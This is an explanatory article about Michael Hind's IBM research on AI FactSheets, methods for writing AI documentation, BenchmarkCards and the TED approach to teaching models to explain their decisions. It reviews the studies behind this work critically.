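# Michael Hind on AI FactSheets and documentation for trustworthy AI

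## What is an AI FactSheet, and why did Hind and his colleagues propose one?

Michael Hind is a computer scientist and Distinguished Research Staff Member at IBM Research, where he works on the fairness, explainability and transparency of AI systems. He came to the subject fairly late. After earning a doctorate at New York University in 1991, he taught computer science for seven years at the State University of New York at New Paltz. At IBM he ran departments in programming languages, software engineering and cloud computing, according to O'Reilly's conference biography, *Michael Hind* (2019). His work on Jikes RVM, a system for running Java programs, won a software award in 2012. IBM's own profile, *Michael Hind*, credits him and his colleagues with two open-source toolkits, AI Fairness 360 and AI Explainability 360, and a commercial product called AI FactSheets. By 2022 he was leading the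 FactSheets project, according to *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022).

A FactSheet is a structured record of an AI model's or service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. The people who made the system fill it in for those deciding whether to use it. At the launch, Aleksandra Mojsilović, a co-author of the proposal and head of AI foundations at IBM Research, compared it to the nutrition label on food. VentureBeat reported that she complained the industry had no agreed way to create, test, train, deploy or evaluate AI services.

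In this work, transparency means that the makers of an AI system disclose how they built, tested and deployed it. Explainability means that they can give a person reasons for a particular output, such as why a bank's model turned down her loan. A company can be entirely open about how it made a system even if nobody can explain the system's individual outputs. The system's FactSheet would then record, under explainability, that it offers no explanations.

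Hind was first author of the version the group posted in August 2018. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) expanded it for the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. The journal version lists its fourteen authors alphabetically, so the fact that Matthew Arnold comes first instead of Hind doesn't indicate who led the work. The document's name also settled between the two versions. The 2018 questionnaire calls it an "SDoC", short for supplier's declaration of conformity, an older kind of document that much of the design is based on.

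### The supplier's declaration

A supplier's declaration of conformity is a supplier's written assurance that a product meets stated requirements. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *Suppliers Declaration* as an "attestation by the product supplier". Telecommunications and transport companies use these declarations, which are often voluntary and usually based on the supplier's own tests.

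Other industries have stricter requirements. American manufacturers can often declare for themselves that a consumer product complies with safety rules, but a laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission must test children's products. Independent agencies rate corporate bonds. A company that sells stock writes its own disclosure, which the Securities and Exchange Commission examines and sends back for correction. Arnold and colleagues surveyed these arrangements and chose one of the lightest for AI, at least to begin with, hoping that customers would come to expect it.

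The supplier's declaration, the model for FactSheets, fits AI only in part. Arnold and colleagues cite the American National Standards Institute's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, which lists the conditions under which such a declaration may be appropriate. These include generally low risks from non-compliance, penalties that deter it, efficient recourse for those affected, and a fast-moving industry with a history of compliance. AI was moving fast, but Arnold and colleagues worried most about its use in credit applications, court decisions and medical recommendations, where the risks are hard to call low.

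A declaration of conformity also needs a standard to conform to, and AI services had no standard tests. Without them, a FactSheet is a long questionnaire that the supplier answers in prose. Arnold and colleagues wanted the industry to codify metrics and test conditions, because a supplier with a free choice "may choose conditions that present the service in a favorable light". They thought that sufficiently precise specifications could even spare suppliers third-party testing, since customers could reproduce the results themselves.

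### Why document the whole service?

Other researchers were also proposing documents for AI. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) had already borrowed an idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet for a dataset explains why the creators made it, what it contains, how they gathered and cleaned the data, which uses they recommend, and how they distribute and maintain it. Two months after Hind's group posted the first version of its proposal, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages for a trained model. A model card states the model's intended and out-of-scope uses. It also breaks test results down by group and by combinations of groups, so a reader can see the error rate for older women, for example, as well as for women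 and for older people.

Hind's group chose to document the AI service, meaning a function that customers use over the cloud, usually by sending requests from their own software. A simple service turns recorded speech into text. A more complicated one returns the speech in another language, and may combine a speech recogniser, a translation model and a speech synthesiser. A software developer who buys the translation service sends in audio and gets audio back, without handling the models or their training data. Datasheets and model cards would describe those models and data but not the service the developer uses.

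A developer who uses an AI service probably knows less than the people who built it. Arnold and colleagues point out that data scientists mostly produce these services and software developers mostly consume them. They mention food labels and Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient appliances, because a standard format matters more when the reader lacks the writer's expertise.

Their remaining reason comes from safety engineering, where a system built from safe components can still be unsafe, and it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe components. Suppose the translation model in the example above did well in tests on clean written text. In the service, it translates the speech recogniser's output, including any mistakes, and a misheard "not" can reverse the meaning of a medical instruction. Both models might do well in separate tests, and only a test of the whole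 service would catch the error.

The smaller documents are still useful alongside a FactSheet. The FactSheet questionnaire has a place to attach datasheets for the data behind a service. When a company builds its service from another company's parts, Arnold and colleagues would like the supplier to provide FactSheets for those parts, which the company can include in its own. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that FactSheets could accompany model cards, although they list FactSheets among descriptions of datasets, while Hind's group proposed them for AI services.

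The datasheet and FactSheet proposals differ on automation. Gebru and colleagues do not want software to fill in datasheets, because they want creators to reflect on what they are doing and perhaps change it. Arnold and colleagues regard completing a FactSheet as laborious and foresee automating nearly all of it. Each position makes sense for some of the questions. Software can log a training setting or a test score, but it is much less clear how it would identify who the service might harm. Hind later co-wrote Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues' *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* with researchers who had worked on the datasheets and model cards papers.

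### The questions

Arnold and colleagues sort their proposed questions into five groups: statement of purpose, basic performance, safety, security and lineage.

In the statement of purpose, the supplier identifies itself and describes the service, its techniques, its target users and the fields where it has been used. One of the more useful questions here is whether the output goes straight into another machine or a person looks at it first, because the same error rate means something quite different in the two cases.

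Basic performance covers the test data, the test method, the choice of metrics and the results, including how quickly and reliably the service responds. The supplier also states whether outsiders could check the figures and whether any have.

The safety questions concern unintentional harm. They cover known biases and other risks, consent from the people whose data the supplier uses, redress for anyone the service harms, explainability, fairness, and changes in data over time.

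The security section covers deliberate harm. The supplier describes how someone could attack or abuse the service, how it stores customers' data, and what it would do after a breach. It also states whether it has tested the service against adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to cause a wrong answer. The supplier also uses this section to list applications for which the service is unsuitable.

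Lineage is the record of the data, settings, versions and tests behind a deployed service, kept mainly for audits. If a service harms someone, an investigator should be able to find out which version was running that day, how often the supplier had retrained it and on what data, and in some cases reproduce the output in question.

Hind and his colleagues did not regard their list of questions as final, and they doubted that any single list could serve every industry. Suppliers may skip questions that do not apply, but more consequential uses call for fuller answers.

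They were stricter about what happens after publication. A supplier may add results from new tests to an existing FactSheet, but it may not remove old ones, even if they are embarrassing. If it changes the service, it has to issue a new version of the FactSheet. Over the years, a service would build up a series of fixed records. A customer could compare these records, or compare the results from development with how the service performs in use.

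However, the rule protects only results that somebody has entered, so a supplier could run five tests and record only the best one without removing anything. Arnold and colleagues expect development software to capture most of the information in a secure and auditable way, which would make such selection harder, at least for tests the supplier runs inside the system.

### What "safety" means

Hind and his colleagues define safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from gaps in knowledge.

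Risk has a precise meaning in machine learning. Developers assign a loss to each prediction, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The risk of a model *f* is its expected loss over all the cases it might meet:

R(*f*) = E[L(*f*(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, L is the loss, and E denotes the average over the distribution from which cases come. Nobody can know this average exactly, so developers estimate it from a finite test set of n cases:

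R̂(*f*) = (1/n) Σ L(*f*(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A bigger test set makes the estimate more precise, but only for the kinds of cases in the test set. If customers use the service on other kinds of cases, the estimate can be very precise and still wrong. Arnold and colleagues see the main uncertainty in machine learning as an unknown mismatch of this sort, between the data developers used to train the model and the data they ideally should have used.

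That idea connects topics that might otherwise seem unrelated. When the ideal data are those the service receives in operation, the mismatch is dataset shift, a common reason models perform worse after release. But the ideal data can also be those of a fairer world than the one that produced the training data. A model trained on decades of prejudiced hiring decisions may predict those decisions very well, but an employer would still be wrong to use it. A common fairness check is whether some measure of risk is roughly equal across groups defined by attributes such as race or gender. The paper also warns that there are many definitions of fairness and that some of them provably conflict.

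Explainability belongs under safety for a related reason. A person who can follow how a model works may notice that it relies on a quirk of the training data that will not hold when the model is deployed. The authors admit that nobody has a satisfactory quantitative definition of interpretability and there may never be one.

### A fingerprint service, worked through

The 2018 version contains two invented examples, which the journal version leaves out. One is the declaration of Raj Kumar Biometrics Services, a fictitious company that verifies fingerprints over the cloud. A customer's device sends a fingerprint image and a claimed identity, and the service reports whether the image matches the print on file. The intended buyer is a lock manufacturer that supplies call centres. An employee types a seven-digit number and puts a finger on a sensor, and the door unlocks or stays locked without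 anyone reviewing the decision.

The company tested its service on a public fingerprint database and reports an equal error rate of 3.7%. The system scores how similar two prints are and accepts the match if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more legitimate users. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. At that threshold, this system would accept 3.7% of impostor attempts and refuse 3.7% of genuine ones, or about one in 27 of each.

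Someone who sells locks would probably want a stricter setting, and the company provides figures for that too. The system refuses 6.0% of genuine attempts if it may accept no more than 1% of impostors, and 12.4% if it may accept none of the impostors in the test. If these figures carried over to a call centre with 500 staff, 30 people would fail their first scan each morning at the first setting and 62 at the second. This information is useful, and a marketing brochure would probably omit it.

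A careful buyer would also find gaps. The company does not disclose which threshold its service uses. It names a further measure, the refusal rate when the system accepts 0.1% of impostors, but reports no result for it. The lineage answers show that the company trained its models on images from the same public collection it used for testing. It tested on a separate held-out set, so the figure is not necessarily invalid, but it is little evidence of how the service performs on fingerprints from other sources. No third party has tested the service, although one could, because the database is public and the service accepts outside requests.

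The safety answers are the most instructive part. The company acknowledges that the service works less well for children and people with a history of manual labour, that people without fingerprints cannot use it, and that it offers no means of redress. Images from other types of sensor give "extremely poor performance". To check fairness, the company tried the service on its own employees and other office workers in its building, a group that included men and women, younger and older adults, and a range of skin tones. It found no systematic difference in performance and took no steps to reduce bias.

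Hardly anyone in that building is likely to do manual labour, and presumably none of them are children. The company tested for unfairness on a sample that leaves out the people for whom, by its own account, the service works worst. It gives no sample size and no error rates by group, although the questionnaire specifically mentions those rates. A buyer who saw only the company's statement that it had found no systematic difference would be misled, but the two answers appear a few lines apart, so a reader can easily see that the test was weak.

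This might be good enough for the lock manufacturer, because call-centre staff resemble the people in the test. A firm that wanted to control entry to a building site or a school would have reason to look elsewhere, or to run its own trial first. But the buyer has to notice the problem, because the procedure does not require the supplier to repeat its fairness check with manual workers, or prevent it from publishing the declaration as it stands. Hind and his colleagues wrote both the questions and the answers, so the example illustrates what a declaration could reveal but is not evidence that real suppliers would be as candid.

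Suppliers can also decline to answer a question by responding "Proprietary." The fingerprint company does this when asked how it trained its models, when it last updated them, and how it monitors their performance over time. Arnold and colleagues allow this because some details have competitive value. Their example is a service that detects fraudulent health-insurance claims, whose supplier may want to keep its algorithm secret. They think such a supplier should still be able to name the general class of algorithm and provide sample outputs with explanations. The fingerprint company offers no such substitute for the answers it withholds. A buyer cannot tell whether the company has a valuable method for monitoring its models or no method at all.

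## Can developers write FactSheets that other people can use?

Hind and his colleagues wrote the fingerprint company's answers themselves, so they had yet to learn how working developers would manage. For *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services* (2019), Hind, Houde and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists about how they documented their models. They then gave nine IBM developers a sample FactSheet with 39 questions and answers, adapted from the original proposal, and asked each to write one for a model of their own. Six of the nine later tried again with only ten questions, each in a one-hour session with a researcher.

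Nearly everyone liked the idea. One data scientist had inherited a model that did badly on new data and wanted to know how its makers had built it. Another had to explain a model's performance to a manager with no background in statistics. Only the most senior interviewee, who had settled working habits, did not see its value.

### What the developers found hard

Some developers had forgotten what they did. In one case, it took several hours over two days to work out how a data scientist had changed a training set of 1,000 rows and 25 columns into one with 12 columns. The dataset was small, and the data scientist was still available to help. A company may never recover this kind of information about an older model whose developer has left.

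Most of the developers answered that the question about bias was not applicable because they assumed bias would not affect their model, even when the researchers' follow-up questions showed that it could. Hind and colleagues add that developers who know the usual bias measures may state only that the training data contain no protected variables, such as race. But a model can still treat racial groups differently if it uses something correlated with race, such as a postcode. This seems worse to me than forgetting, because a reader can see that an answer is blank but can't tell whether the developer thought about bias before writing "not applicable".

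Several participants also worried about trade secrets, and did not know how much they could disclose without helping a competitor.

The most general difficulty was that the developers did not know who would read their FactSheets. A testing team and a regulator need different information. Developers who knew a model well also tended to leave out what a newcomer would need. The researchers had asked them to write for a marketplace where anyone might look for a model, which probably caused some of the uncertainty about readers. But the two exceptions Hind and colleagues found also suggest that it helps to know the readers. A human resources team sent its salary and retention models to a known group of reviewers every year. In financial services, specialist teams wrote about 100 pages per model for regulators whose criteria they already knew.

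The developers appreciated the shorter questionnaire, which had ten questions instead of 39, but still found it difficult and time-consuming. The study included nine developers from one company and gave no count of how many had each difficulty, so it cannot show how common these problems are. Still, the results gave the researchers good reason to stop looking for a better general list of questions.

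### Starting with the reader

Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020), in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, instead proposed a procedure for writing the questions. By then the group had produced FactSheets for nearly two dozen models, with tasks ranging from translation to forecasting crop yields, and had concluded that "one size does not fit all". Their procedure produces a template, the set of questions a FactSheet must answer. The procedure starts with the fact consumers, who will use the document, and then turns to the fact producers, who supply the information.

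One of their examples is an object detector, a model that finds and labels things in photographs, which IBM offered in an open catalogue. Suppose a small team has to document it for software developers who browse the catalogue. The seven steps would go roughly like this:

1. **Talk to the consumers.** The team asks a developer how she chooses a model, what she will decide from the FactSheet and how much data science she knows. Half an hour with one person is enough to begin.
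2. **Talk to the producers.** The data scientist who trained the detector explains what he did that nobody else would know.
3. **Write the template.** The team words each question and decides whether a person or a piece of software will answer it.
4. **Try filling it in.** The team drafts answers itself, looking for gaps and jargon. The detector returns "bounding boxes", for example, and its published FactSheet explains that these are rectangles showing where each object is.
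5. **Have the real producers fill it in.** The data scientist answers the questions about training, and whoever tested the detector answers those about testing.
6. **Have consumers try it.** The developer imagines choosing a model with the FactSheet. She reports what is missing, unnecessary or confusing, and ranks the information by importance.
7. **Repeat for other readers.**

Richards and colleagues illustrate the last step by imagining that the developer builds the detector into a service for a city. Residents send photographs of graffiti, broken glass or open hydrants, and the service uses the phone's location to send a repair crew. The city's ethics board has to decide whether to allow it.

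The board needs to know what happens to photographs that someone could trace to a phone's owner, and whether the service works in bad light and at odd angles. It has little use for details of the model's architecture. It may also ask whether crowded streets make damage harder to detect, because the city could then send more repair crews to richer, less crowded neighbourhoods. A developer choosing a model from the catalogue might never ask this.

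The ethics board is imaginary, though. The catalogue template is also weak evidence for the method, because the interviews with readers seem to have changed little. The template's ten questions are almost word for word the ten from the 2019 study. The researchers had picked those questions because they kept coming up in the first session with developers.

### A trial in healthcare

An IBM healthcare group gave the method a better test by trying it on its own models. *A Field Study of a Human-Centered Process for Increasing AI Transparency* (Piorkowski, Richards and Hind, 2022) describes the group's work on four models over three months. One model helped people investigating fraud in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, find relevant passages in insurance policies. Another, already in its 21st version, predicted the risk of death during a hospital stay. The other two concerned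 surgical complications and people whose health would improve if their social circumstances improved.

The teams finished FactSheets for the first two models and drafted them for the others. The researchers held 17 interviews with 16 people, seven with FactSheet makers and ten with readers. None of the makers had training in human-centred design.

One data scientist tried to save time by skipping the interviews with readers and adapting an example from IBM's website. His team then "realized a lot of this stuff isn't right" and rewrote much of it. Three of the six makers called the first step the most important. In five of their seven interviews, makers said the process had revealed new things to document, including regulatory requirements and the technology needed to run a model. The template for the fraud model also covers when people should stop using the model, which none of the 39 earlier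 questions did.

Readers rated the finished FactSheets highly for qualities including completeness, clarity and organisation. In 16 of the 17 interviews, participants considered FactSheets an improvement on their earlier documentation. The exception was a customer-facing employee who already knew the mortality model well. Much of the praise was for having everything in one place. An employee who dealt with regulation expected to avoid "3 meetings with a group of 5 to 6 people". A team could get much of this benefit by gathering its scattered documents, without following the seven steps.

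The makers reported spending between six and 24 hours each, and their most common complaint was that it was hard to schedule time with readers. Piorkowski and colleagues expect later FactSheets to take less time, because teams can reuse a template with little extra work. The reported hours do not clearly show this. Two people spent a total of 39 hours on the first model, three people spent a total of 33 on the second, and one person had already spent 24 on the third, which was still unfinished. These totals exclude the readers' time.

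Despite the high marks, seven of the ten readers named something that was missing:

| Reader | Some of what the reader still wanted |
|---|---|
| Product manager | Existing deployments, customers, prices |
| Regulatory employee | Known risks, steps taken to reduce them, how to interpret the metrics |
| Business analyst | Which scores count as good or bad |
| Researcher | Data sources, data cleaning, definitions of bias |
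| Data scientist | Past evaluations, customer feedback |

The regulatory employee's list is the most worrying, because a FactSheet for a healthcare model ought to cover known risks. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest that the teams may have consulted readers too few times, about twice on average, or left things out to keep the documents short. The interviews may also have prompted readers to notice gaps they would otherwise have missed. A reader's satisfaction with a FactSheet doesn't reliably show whether it is complete.

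In the first version of the paper, Piorkowski and colleagues described the people making the FactSheets as an independent team. In the latest version, from March 2024, they keep the same figures but acknowledge that the participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and that the findings depend on the participants' memories. All three researchers had also helped to design the method they were evaluating, so participants might well have held back criticism of their colleagues' work.

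The readers were all insiders too, so the study doesn't show whether a hospital, a patient or an outside regulator could use these documents. It also measured opinions of the FactSheets but didn't test whether the answers were accurate or whether reading them led to better decisions. The study is decent evidence that ordinary development teams can follow the method and that their colleagues like the result.

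### What software can record

Much of the work in both studies was finding or remembering facts that software could have saved at the time, such as which data a developer used. Other facts have to come from a person. Hind and colleagues give the example of a European checklist question that asks whether a system might interfere with its users' decisions in unintended ways. Someone who understands the system and its users has to answer that.

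They proposed a shared repository that could receive facts from any development tool, because they did not want to force companies to adopt one set of tools. A manager could also add a sentence there about the model's purpose. They suggested breaking questions that people too readily dismiss as not applicable into a guided series of smaller ones. Arnold, Piorkowski and colleagues (2022) patented an automatic version of the idea in *Generation and management of an artificial intelligence (AI) model documentation*. Their software reads a policy that lists the facts to collect, gathers them for a particular model and uses a template to produce the document.

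IBM had already begun to turn the research into a product. That December, Dobrin (2020) announced its plans for new governance tools, including AI FactSheets. The product is now called AI Factsheets, with a small "s", and customers can no longer run it on its own. They must use it within watsonx.governance, IBM's wider product for overseeing AI, according to *AI Factsheets*, IBM's documentation for version 5.4.0.

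An insurer that wants to process claims with AI, for example, first describes the business problem in what IBM calls an AI use case. Its developers then attach the models they are trying out or prompt templates, which are reusable instructions for a language model. IBM's *Tracking assets in an AI use case* explains that factsheets collect details as the work moves from development through testing to production. For a conventional machine learning model, these can include the source of the training data, measures of accuracy and fairness, and signs that the incoming data have changed.

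Capture is automatic only after someone turns it on. IBM's *Enabling model tracking with AI factsheets* tells users to open a model's details and click "Track this model". If they do this late, the factsheet may miss early experiments, the kind of detail the developers in the 2019 study forgot.

The product also departs from the original proposal, in which Hind and his colleagues wanted suppliers to keep old test results and issue a new FactSheet whenever a service changed. According to IBM's guide to viewing factsheets, as it stood in February 2025, a factsheet holds the most recent activity in each category. If a company evaluates a prompt template before release and again in production, the second set of results overwrites the first. Users can keep a copy by exporting a report, but they have to remember to do it. An investigator who wants to find out what the company knew before release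 would depend on that copy.

IBM still relies on people to answer the harder questions. In December 2025, it added a questionnaire about the risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service* describes questions about an agent's behaviour and the training, inputs and outputs of its underlying model.

Language models can now draft some of the prose as well. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, built one system that reorganises existing model cards and another that writes new ones from the files published with a model. The quality of the new cards depended strongly on what other material was available, especially a research paper about the model. A language model can save a developer a lot of writing, but someone still has to record the experiments it describes.

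### Documenting the tests

FactSheets often include test results, which are hard to interpret without knowing what the tests measure. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024), a paper Hind co-wrote, applied the documentation approach to benchmarks for language models. A benchmark here means a dataset plus the metrics and procedures for scoring a model on it.

Their template has 30 fields in six sections, which cover the benchmark's basic details, purpose and users, data, methodology, targeted risks, and ethical and legal matters. Authors also list known limitations and unsuitable uses, and explain how to interpret a high or low score.

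Two of their examples show why this could be useful. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions, including questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. RealToxicityPrompts tests whether a model produces toxic language when it continues a text. A company might describe either as a test for harmful content, but a good score on one is little evidence of a good score on the other. Readers can also learn from the cards that BBQ covers only certain kinds of social bias, and that RealToxicityPrompts relies heavily on automatic toxicity scores, which can be wrong.

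The 2025 revision of the paper reports two user studies. The researchers first had GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, draft 100 cards from published papers. They told it to include only information stated in the papers and to write "N/A" where information was missing.

They then interviewed ten people with experience evaluating models, including six doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers. Each described how they chose benchmarks and then looked at an example card. They liked the concise, consistent format, and a strong majority thought such cards would help them choose. But nearly all of them wanted an example input and output, and the published template has no field for one. The researchers would probably have caught this omission if they had asked readers before designing the card, as in the first step of the FactSheet method.

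In the other study, the researchers asked the benchmarks' authors to check the drafts and received 25 responses. Ten authors said that everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. Others corrected dataset sizes, descriptions of methods, or risks that did not apply. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the authors largely confirmed the cards' accuracy, which is generous when only ten of the 25 reported no more than minor problems. Newer language models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the result is a good reason to have authors check the drafts.

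Later work at IBM automates some of that checking. *Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) combines information from several sources, uses a language model to write the card, and then scores whether evidence supports each claim. This can catch a claim the language model invented, but is less likely to catch a mistake in the benchmark's original paper.

Sokol and colleagues also matched more than 130 benchmarks to existing lists of AI risks. They found many benchmarks for some risks, such as bias, and few for others, such as the effect of AI on jobs. They do not report how many benchmarks cover each risk, so the size of the gaps is unclear. Some gaps may be impossible to fill with benchmarks, because a model's test answers are poor evidence of how many people will lose work when companies adopt it.

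## How do Hind's explanation method and IBM's open toolkits work?

A FactSheet can record whether a service explains its decisions, but it doesn't produce the explanations. In *TED*, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to produce them that starts with the reader, as the FactSheet method later did. They argue that an explanation must justify the decision, ideally with something the reader can check, and that it must be simple enough for the reader to follow and use the terms of their field. For example, an equation might satisfy a statistician but mean nothing to a patient.

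Hind and his colleagues describe four audiences for explanations of AI decisions. Doctors, judges and loan officers use a system's recommendations to make decisions, and need to know whether to trust them. Patients and loan applicants are affected by those decisions, and want to know whether the system treated them fairly and what they could change. Regulators want to protect the public. Developers want to find the system's faults. Most research on explanation tried to describe a model's inner workings, which mainly helps developers. Hind and his colleagues designed TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions) for the other three groups.

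### Teaching a model to give reasons

The idea comes from how a supervisor trains a new loan officer. She goes through old applications with him, giving the decision and the reason for each, such as "insufficient salary". Eventually he handles new applications alone and gives the kinds of reasons he learned from her.

Developers normally train a classifier on examples that each contain a set of features, X, and a correct answer, Y. TED adds an explanation, E, to each example. The explanation can be a sentence, a number or a picture, as long as the developers can list all the possible explanations. It doesn't have to refer to the features directly, so "loan information is not trustworthy" would be acceptable.

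The paper's example is a system that recommends cancer treatments. It has eight patients, three treatments and five explanations:

| Patients (X) | Treatment (Y) | Explanation (E) | Combined class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A | 1 | A1 |
| 3, 4 | A | 2 | A2 |
| 5, 6 | B | 3 | B3 |
| 7 | B | 4 | B4 |
| 8 | C | 5 | C5 |

In the simplest version of TED, the developers combine each treatment and its explanation into one label, so the classifier learns to choose among five classes instead of the three treatments. If it predicts B4 for a ninth patient, the software splits the label and returns treatment B with explanation 4. The developers can use any standard classification algorithm because the combined classes are ordinary labels.

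Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, express the task in terms of probability:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | y, x)

The left side is the probability of a particular answer and explanation together, given the case. It equals the probability of the answer multiplied by the probability that a person would give that explanation for that answer in that case.

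The model can only repeat explanations from its training data. This is useful for an audit, since a bank could give a regulator every reason its system can offer for refusing a loan, without revealing its algorithm. But a patient whose case fits none of the five explanations would get one of them anyway.

Someone also has to write the explanations. Hind and colleagues cite earlier research in which people already labelling examples could add reasons with little extra effort. Adding them later is harder, because the person who chose the labels may have left or forgotten the reasons. Some developers in the FactSheet study had similarly forgotten how they prepared their data.

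### Tic-tac-toe and loans

The researchers had no suitable dataset with explanations, so they made two. For the first, they labelled each of the 4,520 legal, unfinished tic-tac-toe positions with a preferred move and a reason, using four rules. In order of priority, the rules were to win, block the opponent, threaten to win, and take an empty square, preferably the centre.

They trained a small neural network on 90% of the positions and tested it on the rest. It chose the preferred move 96.5% of the time when trained on moves alone, and 97.4% when the training included the reasons. It got the explanation right 96.3% of the time, so it rarely gave a wrong reason for a right move. The test set had about 452 positions, so the improvement was roughly four moves. A difference that small is weak evidence that the reasons helped, though the results are decent evidence that including them did no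 harm.

The second experiment used about 10,000 real applications for home equity credit, with a record of whether each borrower fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The explanations came from two rules that an algorithm had learned from the data. To pass, applicants with at least 23 satisfactory accounts needed an external risk score of at least 70 and could use no more than 63% of their revolving credit, such as credit cards. Applicants with fewer accounts needed a score of at least 76 but could use up to 78%. An applicant with 30 satisfactory accounts who used half her revolving credit and scored 65 would fail because of her score.

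The researchers used eight explanations, two for good applicants and six for different ways of failing. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, predicted the answer 99.2% of the time without explanations and 99.6% with them. It predicted the explanation 99.4% of the time.

These figures make the method look better than it is. The two rules matched what borrowers actually did only 72% of the time, so a bank that applied them perfectly would still misjudge more than a quarter of its borrowers. TED needs explanations that fit their labels, so the researchers changed the labels that disagreed with the rules, presumably about 28% of all labels. The random forest then only had to learn two short rules from thousands of examples that followed them perfectly. Hind and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracies "may be artificially high", and conclude only that TED can learn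 explanations well when they follow simple logic.

### Skin, smells and missing reasons

Codella and colleagues tried less tidy data and two other ways of using the explanations. In one, a single network predicts the answer and the explanation as separate outputs. In the other, a network learns to place similar cases close together, and the answer and explanation for a new case come from its nearest neighbours.

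One dataset had 2,600 photographs of skin lesions with three diagnoses: melanoma and two harmless conditions. A person without medical expertise had sorted the pictures into 47 groups of lookalikes, and the researchers treated each group as an explanation. A doctor could then look at similar cases alongside the suggested diagnosis. They tested many settings on 600 images, and these four results show the range:

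| Method | Correct diagnosis | Correct group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks for diagnosis and group | 70.5% | 41.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, best setting for diagnosis | 73.3% | 33.7% |
| Joint network, best setting for group | 65.4% | 44.7% |
| Joint network, a compromise setting | 71.5% | 43.2% |

The setting with the best diagnoses gave worse explanations than a separate network did, and the setting with the best explanations gave worse diagnoses. The compromise setting slightly beat the separate networks on both, but such a setting is easier to find among dozens. Even the best setting picked the wrong one of 47 groups more than half the time. That is far better than chance, but a doctor would need to treat the explanation with caution.

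The other dataset described the smells of 476 molecules. The model had to predict how pleasant people found each one, and its "explanations" were 19 other ratings, such as how sour, musky or burnt it smelled. When the researchers divided pleasantness into three levels, their best method was right for 65.2% of the test molecules, compared with 52.2% for the better of two standard methods. The test set had only 69 molecules, so this was a difference of nine molecules. On the original 100-point scale, however, every new method had a larger average error than both standard ones.

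In *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020), Hind, Wei and Zhang asked what would happen if people's explanations were varied, inconsistent or missing. They used the loan data again and added a dataset of 9,999 employees for predicting who might leave. One of the three, a manager with 17 years' experience, wrote rules for the employee data with help from an algorithm. A reason such as "promotion lag" could cover different waiting times in different parts of the company, so an employee's manager would see a familiar idea instead of a formula.

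They compared four classification algorithms. As the number of possible explanations rose from nine to more than 30 in the loan data, the random forest stayed close to 100% accurate on both answers and explanations. Two others became unstable, and their average accuracy on explanations sometimes fell to 50%. One of these, LightGBM, was sometimes 40% worse at predicting answers than it was without TED. This qualifies the claim that developers can use any algorithm.

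The researchers also simulated disagreement, such as between loan officers who define high debt differently. Accuracy fell gradually, and the random forest stayed close to the best possible result for that amount of disagreement.

To fill in missing explanations, they trained a model on the examples that had them. With explanations for only 10% of the training examples, most of the algorithms lost very little accuracy. If this held for real explanations, it would save a company a lot of work. But rules had again generated the explanations, and Hind, Wei and Zhang suggest that the concepts may have been logical enough to learn from a few examples. None of the three papers includes explanations that experts wrote for their own decisions, or feedback from doctors or applicants on whether the explanations helped them.

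### Is it the real reason?

TED predicts the reason a person would give, which may not be how the model reached its answer. Suppose a bank's loan officers turned down people from a poor neighbourhood and wrote "insufficient salary" in the file. A model that learned from those files might refuse people because of their postcode and also return "insufficient salary". Its explanation would match the officers', so a test like those in these papers would count it as correct.

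Hind and colleagues think TED could help expose bias. An officer may find a biased decision hard to justify, and cases with the same explanation should be similar. An auditor might notice if some of the people the bank refused for "insufficient salary" earned more than the people it approved. The researchers did not test this, and a vague enough reason could pass both checks.

Hind and his co-authors answer the main objection to TED by saying that it has a different purpose. It "seeks to replicate the reasoning process of a human domain user" rather than probe the model. They present it as a complement to methods that inspect the model, which they consider more suitable for the model's builders. They also cite European guidance that companies should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision, and research showing that people prefer simpler explanations even when other explanations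 are more likely.

If people prefer a simple explanation even when it is less likely to be true, someone should check it before they rely on it. The researchers' answer is most convincing for a doctor, who can compare the suggested reason with what she knows about the patient. It is much less convincing for a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change, because if she is told her salary was too low when the model actually used her postcode, earning more won't get her the loan.

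The bank could check this without looking inside the model, by changing only the salary in her application to a higher figure and seeing whether the decision changes. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), a newer IBM toolkit that Hind did not co-write, applies a similar idea to language models. One of its methods removes parts of a prompt and scores each part's importance by how much the response changes. The toolkit can then test the scores by altering the highest-scoring parts first. If a model's medical advice depends on a note about an allergy, deleting the note should change the advice, unless the allergy also appears elsewhere in the record. Such tests can show which inputs matter, but not how the model uses them. The toolkit leaves out methods that try to explain a model's internal mechanisms.

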